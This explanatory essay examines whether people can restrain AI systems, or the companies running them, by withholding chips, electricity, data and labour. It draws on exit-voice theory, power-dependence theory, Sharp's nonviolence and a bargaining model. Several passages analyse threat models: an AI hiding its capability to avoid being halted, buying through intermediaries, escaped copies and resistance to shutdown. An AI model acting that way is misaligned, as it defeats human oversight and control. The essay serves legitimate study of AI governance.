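# Refusing to cooperate as leverage over AI that depends on human inputs

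## Refusing to cooperate as a check on a stronger party

People can restrain a party stronger than themselves by refusing it something it needs, as workers do when they strike and customers do when they boycott a shop. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on chips, electricity and data that people supply or control, so those people could restrain an AI system, or its owners, by withholding these inputs. They could do this only for as long as the system or its owners needed the inputs from them.

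An early example comes from Rome in 494 BC, by the traditional dating. Many of the plebeians (the common citizens) had fallen into debt, and their creditors were mistreating them. When the city raised an army against its neighbours, the soldiers refused to march. The Roman historian Livy, in *Ab urbe condita* (1912 translation), writes that they first thought of killing the consuls, the two chief magistrates, to free themselves from their military oath, but then learned that a crime could not dissolve a religious obligation. A man named Sicinius urged them to leave instead, and they crossed the river Anio to the Sacred Mount, a hill three miles from the city. They built a fortified camp and stayed there for some days without attacking anyone. Plutarch, in *Life of Coriolanus*, agrees that they committed no violence. He adds that they cried out that Italy would give them air, water and a place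 of burial wherever they went, which was all they had in Rome.

The city panicked. Much of the army had camped on a hill without fighting the patricians, the hereditary aristocracy that governed the city, and people asked what would happen if a foreign war broke out. The senate sent Menenius Agrippa, a good speaker of plebeian origin, who told the camp a fable. The other parts of the body, angry that the belly did nothing but enjoy its food, agreed to starve it. The hands would carry nothing to the mouth, the teeth would not chew, and the whole body wasted away. Menenius was arguing that the plebeians should go home, and according to Livy he won them over, though a listener could just as well have concluded that the belly needed the hands. In the settlement that followed, the plebeians gained their own magistrates, the tribunes, whom nobody was allowed to harm and who could protect citizens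 against the consuls.

Historians disagree about how much of this happened, and Livy wrote more than four centuries after the event. Bradley (2017), in *Mobility and Secession in the Early Roman Republic*, reports that most historians accept a later secession, in 287 BC, and that some suspect Roman writers of having modelled the earlier ones on it. He accepts the first secession, though not all its details, partly because the story has no close Greek model, since Greek tales of civil strife usually turn violent. Others treat the secession as a military strike, but Bradley calls it a "paused migration", because people moved easily between the towns of central Italy in this period and the plebeians could have founded a town of their own or joined one of Rome's enemies. On his reading, the senate risked losing the soldiers for good, perhaps to an enemy, rather than losing one campaign, as it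 might have in a strike. Given the state of the evidence, the episode is a better guide to how Romans thought such pressure worked than to what the senate conceded in 494.

### Exit, voice and force

The usual terms for this subject come from *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a 1970 book by the economist Albert Hirschman. As Hirschman (1978) restates the idea in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, someone unhappy with an organisation can complain while remaining a member or customer, which he called voice, or leave and take their business elsewhere, which he called exit. He thought economists had paid too little attention to voice, and political scientists too little to exit.

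Exit is used slightly more broadly here to mean ending or withholding one's part in a relationship, such as by quitting, striking, boycotting or refusing supply. A strike counts even though the strikers intend to come back. Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, use the term more broadly still, for any act by which a citizen denies the government her loyalty, including working less or moving her savings after a tax rise. Voice means trying to change the other party's conduct by complaint, protest or demand while staying in the relationship.

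People often need both exit and voice. In a passage quoted in First Things' *Exit and Voice*, Hirschman observed that exit is impersonal, since a firm learns from its sales figures that it is failing and nobody has to confront anybody. But the firm can't learn from those figures why its customers left. *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, a post on a Tufts University site, makes the same point about groups, whose members may have left over a grievance or may just have moved house. Refusers who want a particular concession therefore have to ask for it.

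Force means imposing a loss on the other party by acting on its body, property or machinery, or threatening to. Killing the consuls would have been force. People who exit leave the other side with everything it already holds and withdraw only what they would otherwise have kept giving, so they need not be the stronger party. Hirschman's example of European merchants illustrates this. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, merchants came to hold much of their wealth in movable forms such as the bill of exchange, a written order to pay that let them move money abroad without leaving a trace. Montesquieu thought this had compelled rulers to govern more wisely than they intended, because seizing fortunes at will now only drove them out of the country. Although only the prince had an army, the merchants could leave with some of the prosperity he wanted.

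Exit gives people no leverage over a party that wants nothing from them. When the loser of a village quarrel moves away, Hirschman writes, the likely reaction is "good riddance". Nineteenth-century European governments had similar reasons to accept emigration to America. It removed many actual or potential revolutionaries without leaving industry short of workers, so governments that had once banned emigration now permitted it. Hirschman suggests that the departures also made it safer to extend the vote to those who stayed. In Clark, Golder and Golder's model, a government gives way only to people who can credibly leave and on whom it depends.

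People who refuse to cooperate do not need force, but the stronger party may use force to keep them from leaving. Many people left Ireland and East Germany in the 1950s, and both governments came to see the loss as a threat. Ireland adopted a national economic plan in 1958 that aimed to give people reasons to stay, while East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961 to stop them from leaving.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, distinguishes exit from force as sources of human leverage over AI. In his model, this leverage comes from the AI's dependence on what people supply and from the costs people can impose on it if bargaining fails. The power to impose costs shrinks in relative terms as the AI grows more capable, because a given amount of damage matters less to a system that produces more. Dependence shrinks only as the AI becomes able to do without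 human help. Mohseni assumes, but does not derive, that greater capability will bring this about too.

### What AI systems need from people

An input is anything an AI system needs in order to run, improve or multiply. The main inputs and their present suppliers are:

- Training data: writers, programmers, artists and everyone else whose work AI companies collect or license, as well as contractors who write and grade examples.
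- Research work: researchers and engineers, most of them at AI companies, who now hand part of the work to AI systems.
- Customers and money: subscribers and businesses that pay for AI services, and the investors and lenders who finance new data centres.
- Electricity: utilities, grid operators and the owners of power plants, some of which stand beside the data centres they serve.
- Chips: a few design firms, Nvidia foremost, and the factories that make the chips for them, above all those of TSMC in Taiwan.
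- Maintenance and other physical work: technicians, electricians and builders, along with the people who keep cooling systems and power lines in repair.

Most of these suppliers are companies, which depend on employees and government permits, so a refusal can begin at several points along the same supply chain. Mohseni recommends tracking how much of what AI systems need still requires people, as well as how capable the systems are. A self-sufficient AI, one with enough physical infrastructure to maintain and copy itself without any humans, would need nothing on the list.

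### Companies, rulers and AI systems

People who talk about refusing to cooperate with AI may mean refusing a company that builds it, a group that uses it to rule, or an AI system that pursues its own goals. The arguments differ a good deal between these cases.

Nearly every real episode so far has involved a company. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed, and he was back within days. Companies are fairly vulnerable to such pressure because they can lose revenue, rivals are eager to hire their staff, and their managers want the good opinion of people around them. Even so, exit is often a weak tool against them. *Exit vs Voice*, a working paper from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, compares exit, through boycotts and divestment,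 with voice, in which investors keep their stake and press the firm to change. It concludes that in a competitive world, exit does less than voice to make firms behave responsibly, and that an individual's reasons for joining an exit campaign may not match what would be best for society. That result may not apply to inputs such as advanced chips, which have far fewer suppliers.

People who rule with AI would use it for work that rulers have always needed their subjects to do, such as fighting, policing and keeping accounts. A Roman senate with machines for soldiers could have ignored the plebeians when they withdrew to their hill. Mohseni argues that if AI remains a tool, everyone else is bargaining with whoever controls it, and once they lose their leverage, their welfare depends on how much those in control care about them. The rulers would still need electricity and chips for their machines,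 so power-station crews and chip makers might keep their leverage after most citizens had lost theirs, at least until the government used force against them.

It is not obvious that there is anyone to put pressure on when an AI system pursues its own goals. Mohseni's argument makes no claim about the inner life of AI systems. It requires only that a system reliably acts as if it has goals and would be less successful at achieving them without what people provide. On that view, a power cut is a loss to the AI in the sense that matters for bargaining. But such a system might respond in ways that few companies would, for example by buying through intermediaries who do not know whom they serve. It might also hide what it can do. Mohseni shows that if people would halt a highly capable AI once they recognised it, and concealment is easy enough, a capable system does better by appearing weaker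 than it is. Suppliers might then not learn in time that there was anything to refuse. At present, companies sign the contracts and pay the bills, so anyone who wanted to cut off an AI system's inputs would have to refuse the company that runs it or win that company's help.

Refusals to cooperate with companies are good evidence of whether suppliers manage to act together and how long they hold out. They also show physical limits that apply whoever is in charge, since a data centre without power stops whether a board of directors or an AI is running it. They show very little about how an AI would respond. OpenAI's board faced a threat that would have emptied the company. Other boards have given way to bad publicity or their own members' consciences, and there is no good reason to expect the same of an AI with goals of its own. A refusal that succeeded because a company ran short of something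 is therefore much better evidence than one that succeeded by embarrassing it. Lessons from failed refusals probably carry over to AI more easily than lessons from successful ones. If a company can withstand a boycott because other customers are waiting, an AI that could sell to those same customers could withstand it too.

A lack of refusals is hard to interpret. Clark, Golder and Golder point out that people with no realistic way out stay quiet whether or not their government depends on them, so their silence doesn't show whether it does. Until 1989, most observers thought the East German regime was stable and fairly independent of its citizens. By the same reasoning, if the technicians at a data centre have never walked out, that doesn't show what a walkout would do.

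### Refusing supply and switching a system off

To switch off an AI system, someone has to know where it is running, reach the hardware or hold the administrator's credentials, and do the same for every copy. If the system has goals of its own and would resist, switching it off is a use of force, even though nobody gets hurt. Refusing to cooperate is easier, because suppliers only have to stop supplying it. A chip maker can decline to ship without knowing which systems its chips would have run, and a technician can stay home.

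Refusing to supply an AI system usually works more slowly than switching it off. A data centre that receives no new chips can keep running on the ones it has, perhaps for years, so the refusal mainly stops growth. Withholding training data affects future models but not the present one. Cutting off electricity comes closest to using a switch. A utility that disconnects a data centre shuts it down once the batteries and backup generators run out, and nobody from the utility has to enter the building. However, this also shuts down every other service in the building, which a switch for one system would not do.

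In the halt that Mohseni models, people stop moving to more capable and more independent AI but keep their existing bargain with present systems, so it is more like refusing new chips than switching the AI off. They choose to halt when they expect the later bargain to leave them worse off than they are now. This can happen even when both sides could have gained from going on, because the AI cannot commit to offering generous terms once it is stronger.

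Escaped copies of an AI are hard to stop with any off switch, because there may be nobody who knows where they are running. A copy still needs hardware and electricity from somebody, and that supplier could refuse to provide them if it knew what they were being used for.

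## Why a threat to leave works only on a party that needs you

People who refuse to cooperate can take away only what the other party wanted from them. *Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962) builds a sociological theory on this point. Emerson objected to calling people powerful without saying over whom, since the same person can dominate one acquaintance and give in to another. He argued that power belongs to a relationship, and that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A.

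B depends more on A the more B wants what A provides, and less the easier it is for B to get the same thing elsewhere, taking into account what B would have to give up to do so. Emerson specified only the direction of each effect and left the exact formula to experiment. In this report, dependence means how much a party would lose if a supplier stopped supplying and the party turned to its best alternative, a measure that combines both of Emerson's variables.

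His main illustration is two children who have only each other to play with, so neither can dominate. Then a third child moves into the neighbourhood and befriends one of them. The befriended child now has someone else to play with, and the other, who has done nothing differently, gradually agrees to more and more of his friend's proposals. In the same way, a supplier can lose power over an AI company when a competitor opens, even if the supplier is as good at its job as before.

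Emerson also suspected that how much a group values a member depends more on scarcity than on usefulness. A baseball team may prize its pitcher above its centre fielder because good pitchers are harder to find. By the same reasoning, if any of ten power plants could supply a data centre, the owner of one plant has little leverage over it, even though it cannot run without electricity. Emerson reports some experimental support for the theory. People conformed more to a group when they wanted more from it, and less when other groups accepted them.

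The rule applies to both parties. When a power plant sells most of its output to one data centre, each depends on the other, and either could hurt the other by ending the arrangement.

### A game between a citizen and a government

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* represents this two-way dependence as a game. Before the game starts, the government has taken something from a citizen, for instance by raising her taxes. What it took is worth 1, and the other values in the game are relative to that.

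The citizen moves first. She can leave and get E, the value of her best alternative; accept the loss, carry on as before and get 0; or protest, which lowers her payoff by c. If she protests, the government either returns what it took or ignores her, and if it ignores her, she chooses again between leaving and staying. Whenever she stays, the government gains L, the value of a loyal citizen who goes on voting for it, paying taxes or investing. L therefore measures how much the government depends on her.

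Suppose that E is 0.3 and c is 0.2. The possible outcomes are then:

| What happens | Citizen gets | Government gets |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | E = 0.3 | 1 |
| She accepts the loss | 0 | 1 + L |
| She protests and the government gives way | 1 − c = 0.8 | L |
| She protests, the government ignores her, and she leaves | E − c = 0.1 | 1 |
| She protests, the government ignores her, and she stays | −c = −0.2 | 1 + L |

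Solving the game starts with the last move. A citizen whose protest has failed gets 0.1 by leaving and −0.2 by staying, so she will leave, and the government knows it. The government therefore gets L if it gives way and 1 if it keeps what it took and loses her. When L is 1.5, it gives way. She can foresee this, so she protests and gets 0.8 instead of the 0.3 she would get by leaving without protesting.

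If L is 0.7 and everything else stays the same, the government prefers 1 to 0.7, so it would ignore her. Protesting would leave her with only 0.1, so she leaves at once and takes her 0.3. Leaving is worth as much to her as before, but threatening to leave no longer gets her anything from the government.

She also needs an exit that is better than staying. If E were −0.1, she would stay even after a failed protest, because leaving would bring her −0.3 and staying −0.2. A government with an L of 1.5 could then ignore her and collect 2.5. Knowing this, she would keep quiet. The government therefore gives way only if she has a credible exit and it values her staying more than what it took. Clark, Golder and Golder criticise Hirschman for taking the second condition for granted. He wrote as though losing customers always makes a firm's managers correct their mistakes, which assumes that the firm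 depends on those customers.

A very good alternative can also lead someone to leave without using her leverage. If E were 0.9, the citizen would leave even when the government was ready to give in, because a successful protest is worth only 0.8 to her. Clark, Golder and Golder think this helps explain why wealthy parents who could force a state school to improve send their children to private schools instead.

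### Putting an AI in the government's place

The same game can describe an AI system, or the company that runs it, and the people who supply it. L is the value of their continued supply. The 1 is what the AI or the company has taken from them, perhaps by cutting what it pays for electricity or dropping a safety rule it had agreed to. E is what the suppliers would get by selling to someone else or doing other work.

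The comparison works well for a chip maker with few competitors and other buyers waiting. E is well above 0 and L is large, so the chip maker should get its way. The comparison also works for someone whose job the AI can do itself. L is then close to 0, so her other job offers give her no leverage, however good they are.

Exit is harder to apply to AI. A citizen who moves her savings abroad escapes the tax collector, but people who stop supplying a powerful AI still share a world with it. If it controlled a region's water, people who refused to work for it would have no better access to water than those who agreed, and they would also lose their wages, so their E could easily be below 0. The government in the game also cannot stop a citizen from leaving or seize what she withholds, whereas an AI or its owners might do either.

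The game has only one round, so L cannot change. Clark, Golder and Golder come closer to the AI case in a second version, in which a government raises a tax and an investor threatens to take her money elsewhere. Moving it takes her one period, during which the government still collects the higher tax, much as a data centre can keep using the chips it already has. The government gives way only if it cares enough about later periods. If δ is the weight it puts on revenue one period from now, compared with the same revenue today, the condition is

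δ ≥ 1 − (old tax rate ÷ new tax rate).

For a rise from 20 to 40 per cent, δ must be at least 0.5. Suppose an AI faces the same condition with a supplier it needs today. It values next year's supply at 0.9 of this year's, but it also expects an even chance each year of no longer needing the supplier. That lowers the effective weight to 0.45, which is below the threshold, so the AI ignores the demand. A supplier can therefore lose its leverage some time before the AI stops needing it.

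Clark, Golder and Golder argue that if a government may need its citizens less in future, its promises to them are not believable, and citizens may withdraw their investments now. They suggest that some rulers accepted parliaments partly to make their promises believable. It is much less clear what could bind an AI in the same way once it no longer needed its suppliers.

Suppliers with shrinking leverage may still win smaller concessions. The game lets the government return only everything or nothing, but suppose L is 0.7 and the citizen could ask for just 0.6 of what the government took. If the government agreed, it would keep 0.4 and her loyalty, for a total of 1.1, which is more than the 1 it would get by letting her leave. She would end up with 0.4 instead of 0.3, after subtracting the 0.2 she loses by protesting. Bargaining theory addresses how the two sides might divide such gains.

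### Why powerful suppliers may be quiet

Clark, Golder and Golder warn against judging who has power by who complains. In an extended version of their game, the government first decides whether to take anything. If it needs the citizen and knows that she could leave, it takes nothing, because it would have to return whatever it took or lose her, so she gets what she wants without complaining. Their example is the Wallenbergs, a Swedish family with a reported 40 per cent of the country's stock market in the late 1990s, whose Latin motto praises being over being seen.

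An electricity supplier that never argues with an AI company may have no leverage over it, or so much that the company takes care not to provoke it. Citizens with no way out are also quiet, as East Germans were until May 1989, when Hungary opened its border with Austria and gave them a route to the West. Many then protested in Leipzig and East Berlin, and the government's response, opening the Berlin Wall, showed that it had needed them all along.

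In these versions of the game, where everyone knows everyone else's payoffs, nobody protests in vain. In reality people do, partly because they misjudge how much the government needs them. Uncertainty can also help the weak, because a government that can't tell which citizens are able to leave may give in to some who aren't. So a supplier that would go bankrupt without its largest AI customer is better off if the customer doesn't know that.

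### Rulers who live on oil

Clark, Golder and Golder describe how, by the seventeenth century, English monarchs needed money from merchants and wool producers whose wealth was easier to hide or move than a landowner's fields. The monarchs had to listen to them to keep the money coming. Rulers who can sell oil depend less on their people for money, so they have less need to listen to them. The claim that oil wealth and similar revenue help authoritarian rulers stay in power is called the political resource curse.

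In the game, oil lowers L. Clark, Golder and Golder conclude that oil's share of government revenue should matter more than the amount of oil, and that oil should do the most harm where it arrives before democratic institutions. Canada, Norway, Britain and the United States had such institutions before they had much oil revenue, which may be why their democracies survived it.

The evidence that oil hinders democracy is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross, who did much to popularise the idea, concluded in a 2001 paper that it does, as the Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung reports. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo allowed for lasting differences between countries and found no association between oil wealth and loss of democracy. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the same analysis does show a negative relationship, but only after governments nationalised their oil industries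 in the 1970s and could take the profits. Lall re-examined the dispute with a statistical method for filling in missing data and sided with Andersen and Ross. A relationship that appears only after nationalisation fits the game, because oil that enriches a foreign company does not free a government from needing its taxpayers.

*Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013) pooled earlier studies and found a negative association between oil and democracy, which was large enough to matter but varied considerably by region and type of institution. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compares 12 countries that had an oil shock with weighted combinations of similar countries that did not. Democracy suffered in the long run in most of the 12, but not in those that were already highly democratic, as Clark, Golder and Golder would expect. Guyana is a recent case that does not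 fit the resource curse well. According to Swenson and Schmoll in *Ballots over Barrels*, its democracy is under serious threat from winner-take-all elections in an ethnically divided society and from politicians with little commitment to democracy, but oil has not transformed its politics.

Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, report that scholars still disagree about whether the curse exists, but that substantial evidence shows a lot of oil stabilises governments that are already authoritarian. The narrower finding bears on AI because it suggests that rulers who don't need their people's money are harder to dislodge, even though these rulers still needed people as soldiers, police and clerks. A ruler who replaced those people too would presumably be in a stronger position, but no oil state has tested this.

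A government can also exchange one dependence for another. Foreign aid makes it less dependent on its taxpayers and more dependent on its donors, who can demand reforms if they are able to stop paying. Donors who need the recipient as an ally cannot credibly threaten to stop. Clark, Golder and Golder cite studies that link aid to democratic reform after the Cold War but not during it, when alliances mattered more. Chip makers who supplied a ruler's AI would likewise have leverage only if they could do without his business.

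### Sharp's claim that every ruler needs cooperation

Gene Sharp, the best-known theorist of nonviolent action, thought that no ruler could ever be free of dependence on other people. In *Social Power and Political Freedom*, Sharp (1980) pointed out that a ruler has no more power in his own body and mind than anyone else. The rest has to come from people who accept his right to rule, pay for his government, staff his offices, courts and prisons, and fight in his army. If they withdraw this help, his power shrinks roughly in proportion, even without the violence that people tend to think is needed to weaken a government. If they can keep refusing despite his punishments, the regime is near its end.

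Sharp knew that individuals who refuse to cooperate on their own rarely threaten a ruler, so he put his hopes in groups that can act independently, such as churches, unions, towns and professions. He also accepted that their power depends partly on how much the ruler needs what they provide.

Martin (1989), in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, considers Sharp's theory very useful to activists but too simple as an account of society. It fits a dictatorship, where a ruler faces his subjects, better than it fits capitalism or a bureaucracy, where most people both give and take orders. If workers walk out of a factory, the owner may soon hire replacements. Technology matters too, because a community that can feed and shelter itself without much outside help can refuse more easily. If people came to rely on AI for their food supply or communications, refusing to cooperate would harm them much more.

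A harder case for Sharp is a ruler who does not need the people he oppresses. If he wants their land but not their labour, he loses nothing when they stop work, and he may be pleased if they leave. *Power in Nonviolence Theory* (2010), Martin's entry in the Oxford International Encyclopedia of Peace, discusses the common objection that nonviolence could succeed against the British in India but not against the Nazis, who would have killed those who refused. Martin answers that such a ruler still needs police, soldiers, prison guards and executioners, and the people who feed, clothe and arm them, and that he can no longer carry out his threats when they stop helping him.

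This answer is good but limited, because it gives the victims no leverage of their own. They have to win over someone the ruler does need. The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung called this the great chain of nonviolence. Black Southerners in the American civil rights movement often had little leverage over the white officials who governed them, but their protests moved voters in the North, on whom the national government depended. Such a chain can break at any link, for instance if the guards despise the prisoners or never see them.

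In 1984 the critic Koen Koch objected that so many sources of power build up within the state that a loss of popular support would make little difference. Martin replied that Koch had forgotten the state's own employees, whose cooperation a ruler also needs. That reply would fail if machines did the guarding, policing and record-keeping, because the ruler's orders would no longer pass through people who might refuse them.

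Part of the answer would still hold, since the ruler would still depend on the machines' suppliers. But he would need far fewer people, so he could pay them well or watch them closely. Many might work abroad and never meet anyone the machines had harmed. Sharp expected brutality to backfire, because attacks on peaceful protesters outrage others and lead them to withdraw their support. A chip engineer might be as outraged as a soldier. But a soldier can spare the crowd in front of him by refusing to fire, whereas machines already in service would keep working long after the engineer quit.

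Sharp's argument assumes that the ruler is one human being or a small group, too few to do the work of governing alone. An AI that ruled for its own ends would not fit that assumption. If it could run many copies of itself, it might do much of its own administration, and a self-sufficient AI would need no human help. Sharp's claim is best read as a generalisation about human rulers, who have all needed other people to carry out their orders.

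### When leaving is costly

Clark, Golder and Golder hold that people without a credible exit have no influence. Schoppa's *Taking Voice Seriously* argues that being unable to leave can make people more powerful, because it gives them a reason to organise. If a school gets worse and private schools are cheap, the unhappiest parents leave and nobody is left to fight for it. But if a dictator raises the price of water fivefold, people cannot stop drinking it or buy it elsewhere, so a few protesters may quickly become a crowd. People who cannot leave a place also tend to know their neighbours, which makes it easier to act together.

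In Schoppa's view, governments respond best when leaving is either very easy or nearly impossible. They respond worst in between, when leaving is too hard to be much of a threat, but some people still leave and the rest are not desperate enough to organise. Schoppa argues that Clark, Golder and Golder miss the benefit of difficult exit because they assume that citizens can already act together.

Schoppa accepts that in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, and everyone knows the payoffs, even an organised group must threaten to withhold something. He doubts that politics is usually like that. Rulers often don't know how much their people can bear, and they learn this from protest. Rulers and their people may also share an interest in a healthy economy. He cites research by Ali Ahmed and David Stasavage, who found that rulers in agricultural societies were more likely to set up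 councils where it was hard to judge how much tax the peasants could pay.

This is a convincing objection to the idea that only people with good alternatives can have influence, but it is much weaker evidence that people can influence a ruler who doesn't need them. The rulers in Schoppa's examples want taxes or votes, so what they learn from protest matters to them. Some of what he counts as collective voice, such as deserting a party at an election, is also exit in the broad sense.

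Technicians in a town with only one large data centre may therefore be more willing to organise than technicians with several job offers, and by striking they could withhold work the company needs. People whose work an AI company no longer needs might organise just as well, but they would still have to persuade the technicians, or someone else the company needs, to refuse on their behalf.

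## What human help is worth in a bargain with an AI

In the game between a citizen and a government, the government had to return either everything it had taken or nothing. Most buyers and suppliers can bargain over amounts in between, and the result depends on what each would have without a deal, which economists call the disagreement point.

Suppose a power plant earns 50 a year by selling electricity to a town, and then a data centre opens next door. A deal between the two would be worth 100 in total. Without one, the plant would still earn 50 from the town, and the data centre would make 20 by running on its own generators. The deal creates an extra 30, and if the two split this equally, the plant gets 65 and the data centre gets 35. Now suppose the data centre's owner buys the only power line to the town and could close it, leaving the plant with just 10 if there is no deal. The deal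 now creates an extra 70, so an equal split gives the plant 45 and the data centre 55.

The owner doesn't have to close the line to benefit from it. Both sides prefer this deal to no deal, but the plant now earns less than it did before the data centre arrived.

These splits follow a rule that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950, under which the two sides choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point. Under this rule, neither side does worse than its disagreement point, but a side can still end up worse off than before the two met. Mohseni argues that people could end up in the power plant's position. They might reach a peaceful deal with an AI that both sides preferred to a breakdown, and still be worse off than if AI had never existed.

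### The model

In Mohseni's model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. People get a share x, and the AI uses the rest for its own goal. The other quantities are:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| κ | The AI's capability, or how much it produces from each unit of resources |
| θ | The AI's independence, or the fraction of its output that it could produce with no human help |
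| x̄ | The smallest share that keeps human work and institutions going |
| s | How productive resources are in human hands, where 1 is the level before AI |
| x_h | The share that leaves people as well off as they were before AI |
| δ | The fraction of their pre-AI welfare that people would lose if talks failed |
| γ | The output that people could cost the AI if talks failed, as a fraction of the most it could produce |
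| p | The AI's bargaining power, from 0 to 1 |

If people get at least x̄, they can keep working and the AI is fully productive. If they get less, the AI loses their help and its productivity falls to a fraction θ of its full level.

In his calculations, Mohseni measures human welfare as 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share of resources people hold and s is how productive those resources are in human hands. Each extra unit of resources therefore adds less welfare than the one before. Before AI, people had all the resources, so with x and s both at 1, their welfare was about 0.63. If AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, people reach the same welfare when 5x equals 1, so they need only a fifth of the resources. In general, the share they need to match their old welfare, x_h, is 1 ÷ s.

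Suppose that the AI doesn't care about people and that they can't harm it if talks fail. Alone with all the resources, it would produce κθ. If it gives people a share x that is at least x̄, it has their help and produces κ(1 − x). It therefore gains from a deal only if

κ(1 − x) > κθ, which means x < 1 − θ.

People end up better off than before AI only if x is greater than x_h. A deal that meets both conditions exists only if

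θ < 1 − (the larger of x̄ and x_h).

When s is 5, x_h is 0.2, so exchange can leave people better off than before AI as long as θ is below 0.8. When s is 10, the limit rises to 0.9. Both limits hold only if x̄ is no larger than x_h. If human work needed 0.3 of the resources to keep going, the limit would be 0.7 for both values of s. At θ = 1, exchange can never do this, however large s is, because the AI gains nothing from human help and loses output on every unit of resources it gives up.

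Capability, κ, cancels out because it multiplies both sides of the AI's comparison. An AI that is a thousand times as capable produces a thousand times as much both with and without human help, so the help is worth the same fraction of its output. This is partly because Mohseni's model lets θ and s stay fixed while κ grows. In reality, a more capable AI would probably be more independent, and it might also make resources more productive in human hands, which would lower the share people need. Still, the result is a good reason not to judge human leverage by capability tests, since an AI could pass every mathematics exam and still need technicians to replace its failed chips.

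If people can harm the AI when talks fail, they have a second source of leverage. The AI will then agree to give them any share below 1 − θ + γ, provided that the share keeps them working. With θ at 0.9 and x_h at 0.2, human help is worth only 0.1, so exchange alone falls short of x_h. If people could also destroy 0.15 of the AI's output, it would give up as much as 0.25, which is enough. But if the AI became ten times as capable and people could do no more damage, γ would fall to 0.015 and the total to 0.115, which is again too little. At θ = 1, the threat of harm would be people's only leverage, and the AI would be better off if they didn't exist.

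Mohseni assumes that the AI doesn't care about people, which makes it possible to work out how much their leverage achieves by itself. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes the related claim that states serve people's needs as a by-product of depending on them.

### Why being needed may not be enough

Humans and an AI may not reach a deal that benefits both, even if one exists. Whether they do depends partly on the AI's bargaining power, which in the model includes advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit to a position.

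In one example, an AI has θ at 0.5, s at 5 and x̄ at 0.05, and people would lose half of their pre-AI welfare if talks failed. With equal bargaining power, people get about 24 per cent of the resources and a welfare of 0.70, up from 0.63 before AI. As the AI's bargaining power approaches 1, their share falls to about 8 per cent and their welfare to 0.32, half the pre-AI level. The AI can't push them lower, because they would then be better off without a deal.

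The second outcome would be the same even if θ were 0, meaning that the AI could produce nothing without people. People would need the deal too, and the AI would be better at holding out for good terms. Similarly, a factory owner who can wait three months may defeat strikers who can wait only three weeks, even though the factory produces nothing without them.

Mohseni illustrates this with a path along which the AI gains capability, independence and bargaining power, and people stand to lose more from a breakdown. When s is 3, a deal that benefits both sides remains possible until θ reaches two-thirds. But people fall below their old welfare when θ is only about 0.34, because by then the AI bargains well enough to keep most of the gains.

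Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of values. In 62.3 per cent of them, some deal would have left both sides better off than having no deal, but they reached such a deal in only 36.8 per cent. The gap comes from the AI's bargaining power. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they are not estimates of how likely each outcome is.

The condition on θ holds under any bargaining rule, but the result about bargaining power relies on Nash's. The value of p for a real AI is also hard to estimate. A company's AI might be able to wait indefinitely, or its owners might have loan payments due next month. Still, the result shows that people aren't safe just because an AI needs them. They also need to be able to survive if bargaining breaks down. If they would keep all of their old welfare without a deal, the AI can't bargain them below it.

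### Promises about later terms

People who expect to lose leverage might ask the AI to promise that it will keep today's terms. Suppose θ is 0.2 now and will be 1 in ten years, when people will also be unable to harm the AI. Today, the AI has good reason to promise them 30 per cent of the resources for ever. In ten years, it would have to give up 30 per cent of its output to keep that promise and would lose nothing by breaking it.

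*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that backing out is impossible or carries a penalty. An AI that can break its promise without penalty hasn't made a commitment. A commitment is credible if others believe the party will follow through. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell used the same problem to explain some wars. A declining state may fight now because its rising rival can't credibly promise to keep today's terms later.

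The same problem causes the halt in Mohseni's model, where people keep their present bargain rather than move on to stronger AI. In his worked example, AI capability rises fiftyfold between two periods, and s rises from 3 to 10. He then varies the AI's later independence and bargaining power. If the AI doesn't care about people, then in 65 per cent of the cases people halt and both sides lose as a result.

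Wasteful halts become more common when the AI cares moderately about people. Mohseni writes α for the weight an AI puts on human welfare and 1 − α for the weight on its own goal. When α is 0.8, wasteful halts rise to 86 per cent of the cases. People have more to lose by going on because the AI treats them so well in the first period, and they can't count on it to be as generous once it is stronger. The halts disappear only once α passes about 0.995. The exact figures depend on the example, but they are a reason to doubt that a somewhat friendlier AI would always make the transition easier.

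Mohseni recommends that people act while they can still halt the transition and build devices that bind AI to later terms. If they wait, they will have to negotiate over the devices with a stronger AI. Even a device built early would have to bind an AI that may later be able to outwit whoever enforces it, and he doesn't describe a device that could.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses the similar problem of how the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't trample them if AI gave it a decisive advantage. It concludes that this would be hard if they were very confident that America would gain the advantage and want to use it, but more feasible if they were unsure. Reassurance may be enough to stop a worried state from starting a war, but people who are about to give up their leverage over an AI need more, because they will have to live with the terms afterward.

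Some people hope that law could hold AIs to a bargain. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a 2024 post, Matthew Barnett argues that AIs with goals of their own would have less reason to deceive people or rebel if they could own property and sign contracts. The argument is plausible for the AIs he starts from, which can't yet take over the world, because breaking the law could get them shut down. Mohseni replies that such rights support trade only while an AI gains more by trading than by breaking the rules. Once it no longer needs people, the law has to deter violations in some other way, and whoever enforces it must be strong enough to do so.

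### Comparative advantage

A common reason for optimism is that people can keep good jobs even if AI is better at all of them. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024) compares AI to a venture capitalist who hires a secretary even though he types faster himself, because an hour of his deal-making is worth more than an hour of his typing. Economists call this comparative advantage, which means that each party does the work that requires it to give up the least.

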